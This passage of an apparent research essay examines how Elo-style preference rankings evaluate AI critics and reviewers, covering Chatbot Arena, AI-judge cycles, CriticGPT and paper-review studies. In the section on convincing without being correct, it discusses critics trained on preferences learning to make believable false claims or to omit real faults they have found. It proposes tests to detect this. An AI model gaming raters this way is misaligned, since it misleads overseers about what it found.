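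In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) report that chatbot rankings also vary by language. They fitted separate rankings to parts of a dataset of about 89,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages. The top five models overall moved by an average of 5 to 14 places in rankings for single language families. One of them, Grok-4, ranked 52nd in Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew.

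Some of this movement is probably noise. Moondra and colleagues fitted rankings to groups with as few as 50 votes, in which each of the 52 models would appear fewer than two times on average. Rankings fitted to small samples produce extreme scores and match the votes they were fitted to well. But scores were less spread out in random groups of votes than in language groups, which suggests that the effect is at least partly real. Testing each ranking on votes left out of the fit would give a better estimate of the effect's size.

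They also report that 72% of decisive votes were "canceled" by opposite votes on the same pair of models. That would happen if every pair split 64 to 36, which is a lead of 100 Elo points. Ordinary noise in individual votes could produce such a split, so the 72% figure doesn't necessarily mean that groups of users disagree deeply.

### AI judges that contradict themselves

Most recent evidence on how often cycles occur comes from AI judges. When a judge compares three answers to one question in pairs, its three choices have eight possible outcomes. Two of these are cycles, so a judge that chose at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time.

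In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two older OpenAI models compare the answers of 20 chatbots. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among three chatbots were inconsistent on 4.0% of instructions when the chatbots differed clearly in quality, and on 8.5% when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent on 21–23% in both situations, not far from random choice. On more than 96% of instructions, swapping the order of the two answers in each pair changed at least one of its three preferences.

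When GPT-4-Turbo judged the 20 chatbots, its preferences contained no cycles once averaged over all instructions and both orders, but some milder violations of transitivity remained. For example, GPT-4-Turbo, which was also a contestant, tied with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo should have beaten Claude 3 Opus at the same rate, but it won 72% of the time.

Xu and colleagues also ranked 20 chatbots by their win rates against a single opponent, with each chatbot serving as the opponent in turn. Only 20% of the chatbots kept the same rank whichever opponent was used. Sampling noise must explain some of this, because close competitors easily swap places. Comparing every pair of chatbots and fitting a Bradley-Terry model brought the ranking slightly closer to Chatbot Arena's, with a rank correlation of 96.4% instead of 95.0% after adjusting for length. This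 is another reason to compare systems added later, such as TreeReview, with several opponents.

Newer judges are not always more consistent. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Sensitivity to presentation order may explain many of these cycles. When *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) counted only sets of three summaries for which the judge's preferences stayed the same after the order changed, at most 1.7% were cycles. But those sets are probably easier to judge.

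Gupta and Kumar (2026) argue in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* that a low rate of cycles can hide inconsistent judgments on particular texts. They had four AI judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the judges assessed coherence, cycles occurred in 0.8% to 4.1% of triples, yet 33% to 50% of the documents had at least one.

The second range looks worse than it is because eight summaries form 56 triples, so even rare cycles affect many documents. At GPT-4o-mini's cycle rate of 1.4%, cycles scattered at random would affect about 55% of documents, and the observed share was 47%. Mistral-Small's cycles were more concentrated. At its rate of 4.1%, random scatter would affect about 90% of documents, but only half had any cycles, and in one document 30% of the triples were cycles.

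Gupta and Kumar also tried removing the cycles by reversing as few preferences as possible, but this did not consistently bring the rankings closer to human ones. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, instead discard inconsistent data before fitting. They reword each prompt several times, have a judge compare all the models' answers to each version, and keep only the versions with few cycles. This should help if the cycles come from the judge's errors, but if they come from real differences in what the models are good at, it would remove the evidence of those differences and make the rating model seem to fit better than it does.

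### Two votes out of 57,477

Even without cycles, a ranking can depend on very few comparisons. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. In a set of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, removing two was enough to move one version of GPT-4 ahead of another for first place.

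In both votes, the second-placed model lost to much weaker ones, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have a large effect on the scores because the fitted scores implied that the loser was almost certain to win. Still, a single vote moves the score of a model with thousands of comparisons by only a fraction of a point. The two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied, and a reader who ignored tiny gaps would have missed little.

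In MT-bench, experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions, and changing the top-ranked model required removing 92 of the 3,355 human judgments. Rankings based on AI judges were not consistently easier or harder to change this way than rankings based on human judges.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, also tried reversing votes, and three reversals changed the leader in the Chatbot Arena data. Random changes hardly affected the rankings, so these figures describe the worst case. It took about 13 times as many changes, on average, to make one model overtake another so clearly that their 95% intervals no longer overlapped.

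When two critics are compared directly and ties count as half wins, removing a share $2p - 1$ of the comparisons, all of them wins for the leader, reduces a preference rate of $p$ to 50%. CriticGPT's preference rate over human critics on naturally occurring bugs was 62.8%, so that share is about 26%, and a few odd judgments could not have produced the result. Removing less than 3% of the comparisons would erase TreeReview's lead over ProReviewer on verifiability.

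### The Leaderboard Illusion

Selective reporting can distort a ranking even when every vote is honest. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues criticise Chatbot Arena for letting companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the best score. They found that Meta had 27 private models on the site shortly before it released Llama 4. Some of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the site.

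The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. Among ten identical critics, it will be 1.54 standard errors too high on average. CriticGPT's lead over human critics has a standard error of about 17 points, so picking the best of ten equally good versions in a test of that size would inflate the measured lead by about 26 points on average.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model to Chatbot Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena, the company that runs the site, replied that the two scores' intervals overlap and that the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that publishes only the higher score still benefits from the noise.

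The dispute is about the size of the benefit. The paper's simulations give about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. Arena objects that these figures depend on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. Arena estimates the benefit at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. A rough calculation for 50 identical models with 3,000 votes each gives 14 points, so luck alone could plausibly produce Arena's figure. If the versions differ in quality, part of the benefit of choosing the best is a real improvement rather than bias.

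A study of critics has less protection because it usually has hundreds of comparisons per critic instead of thousands, and it ends without collecting new ones. Researchers who choose among several versions of a critic should therefore test the chosen version again on new programs. Arena planned a similar safeguard for companies that test more than ten models in parallel. The published score would stay "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes.

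Removing competitors can also change a ranking if the problems change over time. Singh and colleagues simulated four models on two kinds of task, with most comparisons using the first kind in the first half and the second kind in the second half. Model B beat D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% on the second. When D dropped out halfway, the data included its early losses but not the wins it would likely have had later, and the final ranking put B and C too high and A and D too low. The same could happen in a critic study that collects human critiques only in the first month, on easy bugs, and keeps those results in the ranking when it later tests new models on harder bugs.

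A third problem is training on data from the test's own raters and tasks. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model with different amounts of Chatbot Arena data. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site, the win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training examples. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, did not improve. Arena points out that an AI judge rather than people scored ArenaHard.

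Critics can hardly avoid gaining an advantage from being evaluated by the same group of people whose preferences they were trained on. OpenAI's contractors supplied the comparisons used to train CriticGPT and later evaluated its critiques. CriticGPT could therefore have learned what these raters like, including preferences that other programmers don't share. Evaluating it with raters from elsewhere would show how much this matters.

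### Checks a study can run

The simplest check is to list the observed and predicted preference rates for every pair, as in the table for the three-critic cycle. Each observed rate is 10 percentage points, or two standard errors, from its prediction. One such gap might be chance. Squaring each gap, measured in standard errors, and adding the squares tests all the pairs together. The total here is 12. If the model were right and the comparisons independent, a total at least this large would occur about once in 2,000 studies.

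With three critics, another check is to add the Elo leads of A over B, B over C, and C over A. If a single strength per critic explains the results, the total should be about zero. In the cycle, each lead is 70 points, so the total is about 210, with a standard error of about 60. In the earlier example, in which A beat both B and C, the total is $108 + 70 - 164 = 14$, which could easily be due to chance.

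These checks require more pairs of critics than the model has independent rating gaps. ProReviewer's first round had five critics, which make ten pairs but only four independent gaps, so the results could contradict the model in six independent ways. The paper's chart of win rates covers only comparisons that involve ProReviewer, so readers cannot run the checks from it.

Scores can fit well overall and still miss differences between kinds of problem, so researchers should also fit them separately for each kind. They should choose the categories before looking at the results, because anyone who tries enough categories will find one where the ranking changes. Separate scores are less precise, and splitting the tasks into four equal groups doubles the width of the intervals. To tell whether the separate rankings are worth having, researchers can set aside some tasks and check whether the separate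 fits predict the results on those tasks better than the common fit does. If they know what mix of problems the critic will face in use, they can weight the results to match it.

To test how fragile a ranking is, Huang, Shen and colleagues estimate how much each comparison affects the gap between two competitors, remove the most influential comparisons and refit the scores. This took less than three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes. The influential comparisons are worth rechecking, since some may be misreadings or slips. But a surprising judgment isn't necessarily wrong, and researchers shouldn't delete it from the final results just because it changes the ranking.

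Recomputing the ranking with each critic left out in turn is also worthwhile. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that removing one influential competitor can reorder many of the others. If two critics swap places when a third is removed, their order depends on how each did against the third, and the best way to settle it is to compare the two directly more times.

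## Whether the preferred critic finds more real faults

A high Elo score shows that raters like a critic's work, but someone who uses the critic wants to know whether it finds real faults. Preference and fault-finding agree most closely when raters know which fault to look for. They agree less when a critic makes false or trivial complaints, which lower its preference score less than its accuracy. The evidence comes from studies that measured preference alongside something else, beginning with the CriticGPT study of June 2024. Its models and error rates are now far out of date, but it measured both preference and fault-finding on the same programs.

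### Known bugs

On programs with inserted bugs, CriticGPT ranked first, ChatGPT second and the human critics last, both in raters' preferences and in bugs caught. Raters preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time, and the models caught many more of the bugs.

Some of this agreement is built in, because raters checked each critique for the reference bug before they scored its overall quality.

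The human critics had a reasonable chance of finding the bugs. They took a median of about 50 minutes per program and could run the code and consult manuals. McAleese and colleagues give three reasons why they did poorly, in order of importance: they made fewer comments, they sometimes didn't know the library a program used, and some bugs were very hard to spot. McAleese and colleagues add that some people could surely beat these models. The programmers were typical of OpenAI's contractors, not the best available.

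Longer critiques tend to catch more bugs, but length can't explain CriticGPT's lead over ChatGPT. Without its search procedure, CriticGPT wrote more concise critiques than ChatGPT and still missed fewer inserted bugs. ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much computing power in its initial training to catch as many, by a rough extrapolation.

### Fewer misses, more false alarms

On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 62.8% of the time, and preferred critiques by programmers working with CriticGPT to critiques by programmers alone 60.4% of the time. CriticGPT and the programmers working with it also wrote more comprehensive critiques than programmers alone, so in these comparisons the preferred critics were also better at finding faults.

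The critics rank differently on preference and accuracy. Programmers working alone reported the fewest hallucinated bugs and nitpicks, followed by the teams, CriticGPT and then ChatGPT. Both models reported far more than the programmers did. Raters therefore preferred the critic with more false and trivial complaints, presumably because it missed fewer bugs.

The teams' critiques were more accurate because of how the programmers worked. Each started with CriticGPT's critique already filled in, then often left comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded comments or added new ones.

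In another sample critique, of a different program for the encryption task, CriticGPT objected that the encrypting function doesn't handle input that isn't a string, and that the decrypting function returns raw bytes instead of a string. The task specifies that the input is a string, so the first comment is a nitpick. The second describes a real fault, because the user doesn't get the text back in its original form. A programmer who deleted the first comment would make the critique more accurate without removing a real fault.

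According to McAleese and colleagues, the teams caught about as many bugs as the models alone and invented fewer. Yet the published rates suggest that raters still slightly preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the teams', though the difference is well within the margin of error. Perhaps raters didn't notice the false claims that the programmers had removed, or didn't mind them much. The programmers may also have deleted some comments that raters would have liked. Comparing the two sets of critiques directly, with experts marking each deleted comment as true or false, would help decide between these explanations.

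### Searching for a longer critique

CriticGPT's final critique comes from a search procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search, which lets users choose how many problems to report. The search uses the reward model, which OpenAI trained to predict raters' overall scores.

1. The program forces CriticGPT to begin a critique by quoting a passage of the answer, and generates four versions.
2. The reward model scores the four versions, and the program keeps the best two.
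3. The program removes the ending of each and forces CriticGPT to quote another passage, again generating four versions of each.
4. It repeats the selection and extension until it has done four rounds, which produce $4 + 3 \times 8 = 28$ critiques in total.
5. From all 28, it picks the one with the highest value of

$$\text{predicted score} + \lambda \times \text{number of quoted passages}.$$

The number $\lambda$ is a bonus for length, added to a critique's predicted score once for each passage it quotes. Suppose the best critiques with two, four and five quoted passages have predicted scores of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.2. With no bonus, the program picks the shortest. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the totals are 1.4, 1.5 and 1.2, so it picks the critique with four passages. With $\lambda = 0.6$, they are 2.2, 3.1 and 3.2, so it picks the longest.

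Without the search, CriticGPT was less comprehensive than ChatGPT on naturally occurring bugs, because it had become cautious and reported only what it was fairly sure of. It had also received less training than ChatGPT. The search made CriticGPT more comprehensive, and raising $\lambda$ added both real problems and false claims to its critiques. The search also made ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive, but they never became as accurate as CriticGPT's.

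McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting was best. The ideal experiment would be to train a separate chatbot with critiques at each setting and compare the chatbots, but they considered this too expensive. They instead assumed that catching more bugs leads to better training data, and warned that a critic could introduce consistent errors of its own.

The formula for the value of a report, $pS - V - (1-p)F$, gives a way to think about the choice. Setting it to zero and solving for $p$ shows that a further comment is worth making if its chance of being right is above

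$$p = \frac{V + F}{S + F}.$$

Suppose a correct comment saves 100 minutes and checking any comment takes five. If a false alarm wastes no further time, a comment is worth making when it has more than a 5% chance of being correct. If a false alarm wastes another 100 minutes, the chance has to be above 52.5%. Neither the reward model nor the Elo score takes these times into account, so the critic that raters prefer may make too many comments for one user and too few for another.

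### Answers once rated flawless

A critic is more useful when it finds faults that people have overlooked than when it catches bugs someone already knows about. McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT critique a large number of answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called "flawless". Most of these answers weren't code. When a critique reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique in front of them.

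In 24% of these reviews, the person said the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of the answers that a first rater had called flawless.

The two percentages cover different answers, so the fourfold difference between them may not reflect an improvement. The 24% refers only to answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, and the 6% appears to refer to "flawless" answers in general. Suppose CriticGPT had reported problems in a quarter of the answers, including every answer that an unaided second rater would have marked down. That rater would then mark down $6/0.25 = 24\%$ of the reported answers without seeing CriticGPT's explanations. CriticGPT would have been good at choosing which answers to check again, but its explanations would have added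 nothing.

McAleese and colleagues don't give the share of answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, so readers can't tell how much of the difference comes from this selection. Giving the same selected answers to some people with the critique and to others without it would separate the effect of the critique from the effect of the selection. The reviewers may also have believed some false complaints, because they had only their own judgment to tell them whether the faults were real.

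Another result suggests that preference and fault-finding agree to some extent even here. When McAleese and colleagues prioritized answers whose critiques had high predicted scores, reviewers were more likely to find a problem and the critiques contained fewer hallucinations. The reward model was trained only on people's ratings, yet its scores gave some indication of which critiques were right.

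### Picking the program that works

Competition programming allows a stricter test, because hidden test cases show whether a program is correct. McAleese and colleagues collected pairs of ChatGPT solutions to hard problems, one that passed and one that failed. Contractors saw both programs with a critique of each and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one. They couldn't run the code.

Accuracy was slightly higher with the critiques, but chance could explain the difference. The critics often failed to find the bug that made a program fail. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the contest was uneven because ChatGPT needed many attempts to produce one working solution, while the critic got a single attempt at each critique.

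The format also disadvantages a critic that tends to find fault. If it reports problems in both programs, a true complaint about the failing program helps only if the reader finds it more believable than a false complaint about the other. Reading two critiques also takes up some of the 20 minutes.

The critic in this test was an early version without the search procedure, so the result may not hold for the final CriticGPT. Still, it shows that critiques from this kind of critic can leave people no better at the judgment they have to make. An Elo score couldn't show this because it only compares critics with one another.

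### Criticisms of *Nature* papers, one at a time

A preference for a whole review reflects its best and worst points together. In their May 2026 study, Kim and colleagues instead had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists first judged whether a criticism was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they rated its significance from 0 to 2, and if it scored above 0, they judged whether it gave enough evidence. The last column of the table gives the share of criticisms that were correct, rated 2 for significance and supported by enough evidence.

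| Reviewer | Correct | Significance | Enough evidence | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

The top-rated human is the reviewer the scientist judged best for that paper. GPT-5.2 scores higher than this reviewer on the combined measure, even though a larger share of its criticisms were wrong.

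GPT-5.2's lead over the top-rated humans comes mainly from the significance of its criticisms. With all papers pooled, 86.9% of its criticisms were correct, 67.7% of the correct ones had the highest significance, and 99.6% of those gave enough evidence, so 58.6% passed all three stages. For the top-rated humans, the figures were 93.6%, 53.5% and 95.4%, so 47.8% passed all three. Significance was also the quality on which the scientists agreed least. When two of them rated the same criticism, they chose the same level of significance 59.9% of the time and agreed on whether it was correct 85.8% of the time.

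The instructions probably contributed to the difference. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms and had to report only significant problems, while the human reviewers had no limit and could add minor points. A limit tends to help when the measure is the share of good criticisms, although Kim and colleagues call it "a stricter bar for AI". A human reviewer who kept only their five best points would probably have a higher share too.

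Counting each scientist's ratings separately, 544 of the top-rated human reviewers' criticisms passed all three tests, compared with 259 of GPT-5.2's. The humans also made more incorrect criticisms, 73 to 58, because they made many more criticisms overall. An author might therefore choose the human review to fix as many real problems as possible, or GPT-5.2's if time is short.

But a longer list can be just as accurate. In a later test on 78 papers, Kim and colleagues allowed GPT-5.4 to make up to fifteen criticisms instead of five. The average number it made rose from 3.6 to 7.4, and the share of good human criticisms it matched rose from 27% to 42%. About 95% of its own criticisms were good in both cases. An AI judge did the marking in this test.

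The scientists' overall verdicts were less favourable to the AI reviewers than the ratings of single criticisms. They judged GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the best human one in 48.6% of verdicts. Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human reviewer in only 32.1%, even though its share of good criticisms was no lower. One likely reason is that the scientists gave longer reviews credit for their additional good points when judging them overall. The three AI reviewers ranked in the same order on both measures.

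The raters knew which criticisms came from AI, both from labels such as "AI Reviewer 1" and from the format. An AI reviewer's criticism consisted of a claim with a heading, the criterion it was based on, and quotations with comments, while a human's was an ordinary paragraph. Only the AI reviewers were instructed to quote evidence, which may have raised their scores and offset any prejudice against them. The study can't separate these effects.

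The scientists made 37 comments about AI reviewers saying that something was missing from a paper when it was there. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 complained that a paper on air pollution in China had not corrected for a known error in climate models. That would be a serious flaw, but the paper describes such a correction and gives an equation for it. An author would spot the reviewer's mistake at once, but a rater comparing two reviews without rereading the paper might take the complaint as a sign of thoroughness.

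About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms matched none in the human reviews, and the scientists judged 82% of these correct. Human reviews would therefore make an incomplete answer key, just as lists of fixed bugs do.

### Counting true and missing statements

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, go a step further and break each critique into the smallest statements that make sense on their own. Precision is the share of these statements that are true. Recall is the share of the statements in a reference critique that the critique also makes or implies. The F1 score combines the two as

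$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

which is high only when both are high. GPT-4 wrote the reference critiques, split the texts into statements and did the marking. The critiques dealt with flawed AI answers to questions and with summaries, and the table gives average scores for each critic.

| Critic | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
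| Human | 83.2% | 60.7% | 64.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.8% | 64.3% | 68.7% |
| AUTO-J | 76.4% | 70.7% | 71.1% |
| UltraCM | 73.6% | 66.8% | 67.8% |
| SelFee | 69.6% | 51.1% | 54.2% |

The human critics were the most accurate, but AUTO-J, a small open model, had the highest F1 score because it covered more of the reference critique. This resembles the CriticGPT results, but here nobody was asked which critique they preferred, so the trade-off between missed faults and false claims is not only a product of raters' impressions.

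The choice of reference favours some critics over others. GPT-4's critiques contained seven statements on average, while human critiques contained 3.3. Every statement in the reference counts equally, so a critic can score higher by repeating two of GPT-4's minor remarks than by making the one important point. The F1 score also weights precision and recall equally, which is no more objective than a rater's choice. Humans would rank first if critics were scored on precision alone.

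Sun and colleagues chose not to compare human and model critiques directly in pairs, because differences in writing style could have misled the raters. They also tested whether better critiques lead to better revisions. GPT-4 revised each flawed answer twice, using a different critique each time. Human evaluators and GPT-4 both tended to prefer the revision based on the critique with the higher F1 score. Choosing the critique by precision or recall alone worked less well, so a reviser apparently benefits from both.

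### Errors planted in papers

*ProReviewer* allows a more direct comparison because it reports both blind human preferences and a test on deliberately inserted errors for the same seven AI reviewers. The test used three altered versions of each of 115 conference papers, and each version had one logical error. The error exaggerated a finding, changed a result so that it contradicted the conclusion, or changed a conclusion so that it no longer followed from the result. An AI judge decided whether any weakness listed in a review identified the error.

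| System | Exaggerated finding | Changed result | Changed conclusion | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProReviewer | 24% | 29% | 27% | 27% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 9% | 26% | 27% | 21% |
| TreeReview | 10% | 20% | 26% | 19% |
| ReviewRL | 12% | 16% | 22% | 17% |
| AgentReview | 10% | 16% | 20% | 15% |
| DeepReview | 3% | 2% | 9% | 5% |
| CycleReviewer | 1% | 1% | 4% | 2% |

ProReviewer won three of the four preference rankings and found the most errors, while CycleReviewer came last in all four and found the fewest. For the systems in between, how closely preference tracks errors found depends on which attribute people were judging. The rank correlation between errors found and Elo score is 0.96 for technical depth, 0.89 for both grounding and verifiability, and only 0.49 for actionability. With just seven systems, these correlations are rough, and the two extreme systems raise all of them.

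DeepReview tied for second place on actionability but found only 5% of the errors. A review can specify which experiments to add and still miss a conclusion that contradicts the paper's results. Raters who preferred such a review for its practical advice had a good reason, but their preference shows little about its ability to find errors.

Even the best system missed nearly three-quarters of the errors. Its lead of six percentage points over AI-Scientist-v2 is a little less than two standard errors if the 345 altered papers are treated as independent, so it could be due to chance. Like other tests that count only planted errors, this one doesn't count false alarms.

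Some of the misses came from poor choices about what to report. In 44% of a sample of changed conclusions that ProReviewer failed to report, it had logged the inconsistency but gave priority to other weaknesses in its final review. A system that learns to write what evaluators like may leave out a real fault it has already found. The test doesn't show whether this happened here or whether ProReviewer misjudged how important the faults were.

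A separate audit checked whether ProReviewer's reviews rested on accurate evidence. Two people examined 120 strengths and weaknesses and the log entries cited for them. The entries supported the review's point in 98.3% of cases, but 12.8% of the entries misrepresented the paper, for example by taking a number from the wrong row of a table. A rater who scores verifiability from the review alone, without checking the paper, would miss these errors.

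### Convincing without being correct

Training on human preferences could widen this gap, because it rewards a critic for what raters believe. In a made-up example, adding an obscure false claim raises a critique's chance of winning by 5 percentage points if the rater believes the claim, and lowers that chance by 10 points if the rater recognizes the claim as false. If raters recognize 30% of such claims as false, adding one raises the chance of winning by $0.7 \times 5 - 0.3 \times 10 = 0.5$ points on average, so training would encourage false claims. If raters recognize half of them, adding one lowers the chance by 2.5 points on average, and training would discourage them.

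The CriticGPT results mostly fit the second case. McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT, without its search procedure, with a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount of training on ordinary chatbot data. CriticGPT had higher precision and recall on naturally occurring bugs, so training on preferences seems to have made its critiques more correct as well as more popular. But most of its training examples came with a reference bug that raters could check critiques against, and critics trained only on programs without a reference bug did much worse.

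Because the same pool of contractors supplied the training data and the final scores, the measured rate of hallucinated bugs would not include any false claims that CriticGPT had learned the contractors would believe. Catching the reference bug is harder to fake, so it is better evidence that training helped.

Some evidence for the first case comes from texts other than critiques. Hosking and colleagues found that crowd workers miss more factual errors in assertive texts, and they reported preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models' texts more assertive. Together these findings suggest how a model could gain approval without becoming more accurate, but neither shows that this happens to critics.

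A related problem affects models trained to write a critique comparing two answers and name the better one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnGRICH* that training usually rewards only the final choice. A model can be right half the time by guessing, and training then reinforces whatever critique came with the correct guess, even if the critique only sounds like the reason for the choice.

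A model can also give the wrong verdict but find the fault when it writes a critique. McAleese and colleagues trained models to say only whether someone had inserted a bug into a program. In the tenth of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics caught the bug about 54% of the time. So a test of verdicts alone can underrate a model's ability to find faults as well as overrate it.

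Li and colleagues propose to reward the critique as well. A second model, trained on a small set of human critiques, lists the points that a good critique should make and checks which ones the critique gets right. If $m$ points are right, $u$ are missing and $e$ are wrong, the critique scores

$$\frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}.$$

A critique with three points right, one missing and one wrong scores 0.67. If it left out the wrong point, it would score 0.75. But the formula counts only points on the list, so adding an invented fault that isn't on the list wouldn't lower its score.

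Researchers could test for persuasion directly by saving copies of a critic at several stages of preference training. At each stage, one group of raters would compare its critiques under the usual time limit, and experts who could run the program and had no time limit would mark every claim as true or false. If the preference rate kept rising while the share of true claims and the number of real bugs found stayed level, the critic would be learning to convince its raters without becoming more correct.

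## Replacing human raters with AI judges

Human raters are slow and expensive. Yang and colleagues estimate that the 3,069 judgments lawyers made for *JudgmentBench* took about 242 hours and were worth $48,500, or $16 each. An AI judge is "orders of magnitude cheaper", according to *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026). It can also compare every pair of critics on every problem, so no critic's rating has to depend on a single opponent, as TreeReview's did in the ProReviewer study.

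Replacing human raters with an AI judge changes only the rating step. But the judge is in effect a single rater for every task, so more comparisons don't average out its preferences.

### ReviewerToo and the 3% figure

Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues (2025) used an AI judge for the whole comparison in *ReviewerToo*. Their system has AI reviewers with different instructions, such as a "theorist" and an "empiricist", and a metareviewer that merges their reports. They tested it on 1,963 papers submitted to the ICLR 2025 conference. The judge compared two reviews of the same paper on depth, actionability, balance, clarity and helpfulness, and rated the result a win, loss or draw.

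The researchers removed the names, standardised the formatting and shuffled the left-right order. There could be nearly a million possible pairs, so the researchers allowed for sampling them evenly across papers and types of reviewer. They updated the ratings after each comparison, as in chess, with $K$ falling from 32 to 16 after 30 comparisons and to 10 after 500.

The table compares some of the Elo scores with how often each reviewer's accept-or-reject recommendation matched the conference's decision.

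| Reviewer | Elo score | Matched the decision |
|---|---|---|
| AI metareviewer | 1657 | 81.8% |
| AI "empiricist" | 1558 | 67.6% |
| Top 1% of human reviewers | 1316 | 92.4% |
| AI told to be permissive | 880 | 46.8% |
| Average human reviewer | 540 | 83.9% |
| AI told to be critical | 423 | 53.6% |

The metareviewer's lead of 1,117 points over the average human implies that the judge would prefer the human review about once in 620 comparisons. The reviews are unlikely to differ that much in value. The AI reviewers had to cover a fixed list of topics and cite evidence for each, and a judge that rewards coverage will nearly always choose such a review, even when all the reviews are formatted alike. The human reviewers match the conference's decisions well partly because the conference used their reviews to decide.

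Sahu and colleagues inspected a random 5% of the judgments and report discrepancies in fewer than 3%. They describe this as a check that the judge followed its instructions, which is a much weaker test than having people choose the better review independently. No judge could match independent raters 97% of the time if the raters match one another only about 70% of the time, as in the study by Goldberg and colleagues. The 3% figure therefore suggests that the verdicts were defensible. But for many pairs of reviews either verdict would be defensible, so a judge that always favoured the longer of two decent reviews could pass the same inspection.

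### People and AI judges on the same 200 items

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ActReview*, trained a small model to name a weakness in a paper and then suggest a revision. Two graduate-level raters with peer-review experience compared its output with that of other systems on 200 items, without knowing which system wrote what. The raters made the same choice 93% of the time. GPT-5.4 and Claude also judged the pairs involving three of the other systems, under the same rules.

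The table shows how often each judge preferred the ActReview model overall, with ties as half wins.

| Task and opponent | People | GPT-5.4 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness, against RbtAct | 62.0% | 59.1% | 59.7% |
| Weakness, against DeepReviewer | 72.8% | 73.6% | 72.9% |
| Weakness, against Gemini | 59.9% | 60.5% | 62.3% |
| Revision, against RbtAct | 59.8% | 59.4% | 58.2% |
| Revision, against DeepReviewer | 71.9% | 68.5% | 71.4% |
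| Revision, against Gemini | 54.7% | 54.3% | 55.6% |

Across these and the more specific attributes, GPT-5.4's win rates differed from the human raters' by 1.8 percentage points on average, or about 13 Elo points. Replacing the human raters with GPT-5.4 would have changed the ranking little.

Individual judgments matched less closely than win rates. GPT-5.4 made the same overall choice as people on 81% of the weaknesses and 83% of the revisions, while the two raters agreed with each other 93% of the time. The win rates still agree because the disagreements went in both directions and mostly cancelled out. So a judge can be good enough to rank critics but still be unreliable for deciding which of two particular critiques is better.

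GPT-5.4 had also helped to write the model's training data and had scored its outputs during training, so the model might have learned to write what GPT-5.4 prefers. Claude had no part in the training, yet its win rates were about as close to the human ones as GPT-5.4's were. The largest gap among the 24 comparisons is consistent with such a bias. Against DeepReviewer, GPT-5.4 preferred the model's revisions for actionability 83.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for people and 78.0% for Claude. But that gap is only about two standard errors, and one gap of that size in 24 comparisons could easily be chance.

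A separate human check of 175 comments found a fault that the win rates don't show. The ActReview model presented one possible revision as the only acceptable one in 17% of cases, compared with 6% for GPT-5.1.

### Eight AI graders on legal documents

Yang and colleagues also had eight AI graders judge the legal documents in JudgmentBench. Like the lawyers, all eight identified the intended differences in quality more accurately by comparing documents than by scoring them. The table gives the share of judgments that favoured the document meant to be better, for the lawyers and five of the graders.

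| Grader | Comparing | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

GPT-5.4's scores were below 50% because of its deductions for errors. Between the documents of lowest and highest intended quality, its average positive points rose from 9.4 to 10.3, but its average deductions rose more, from 1.9 to 3.0. The better documents were longer, so there may have been more in them to deduct points for. Longer critiques are at the same disadvantage when raters check whether a critique contains at least one false claim.

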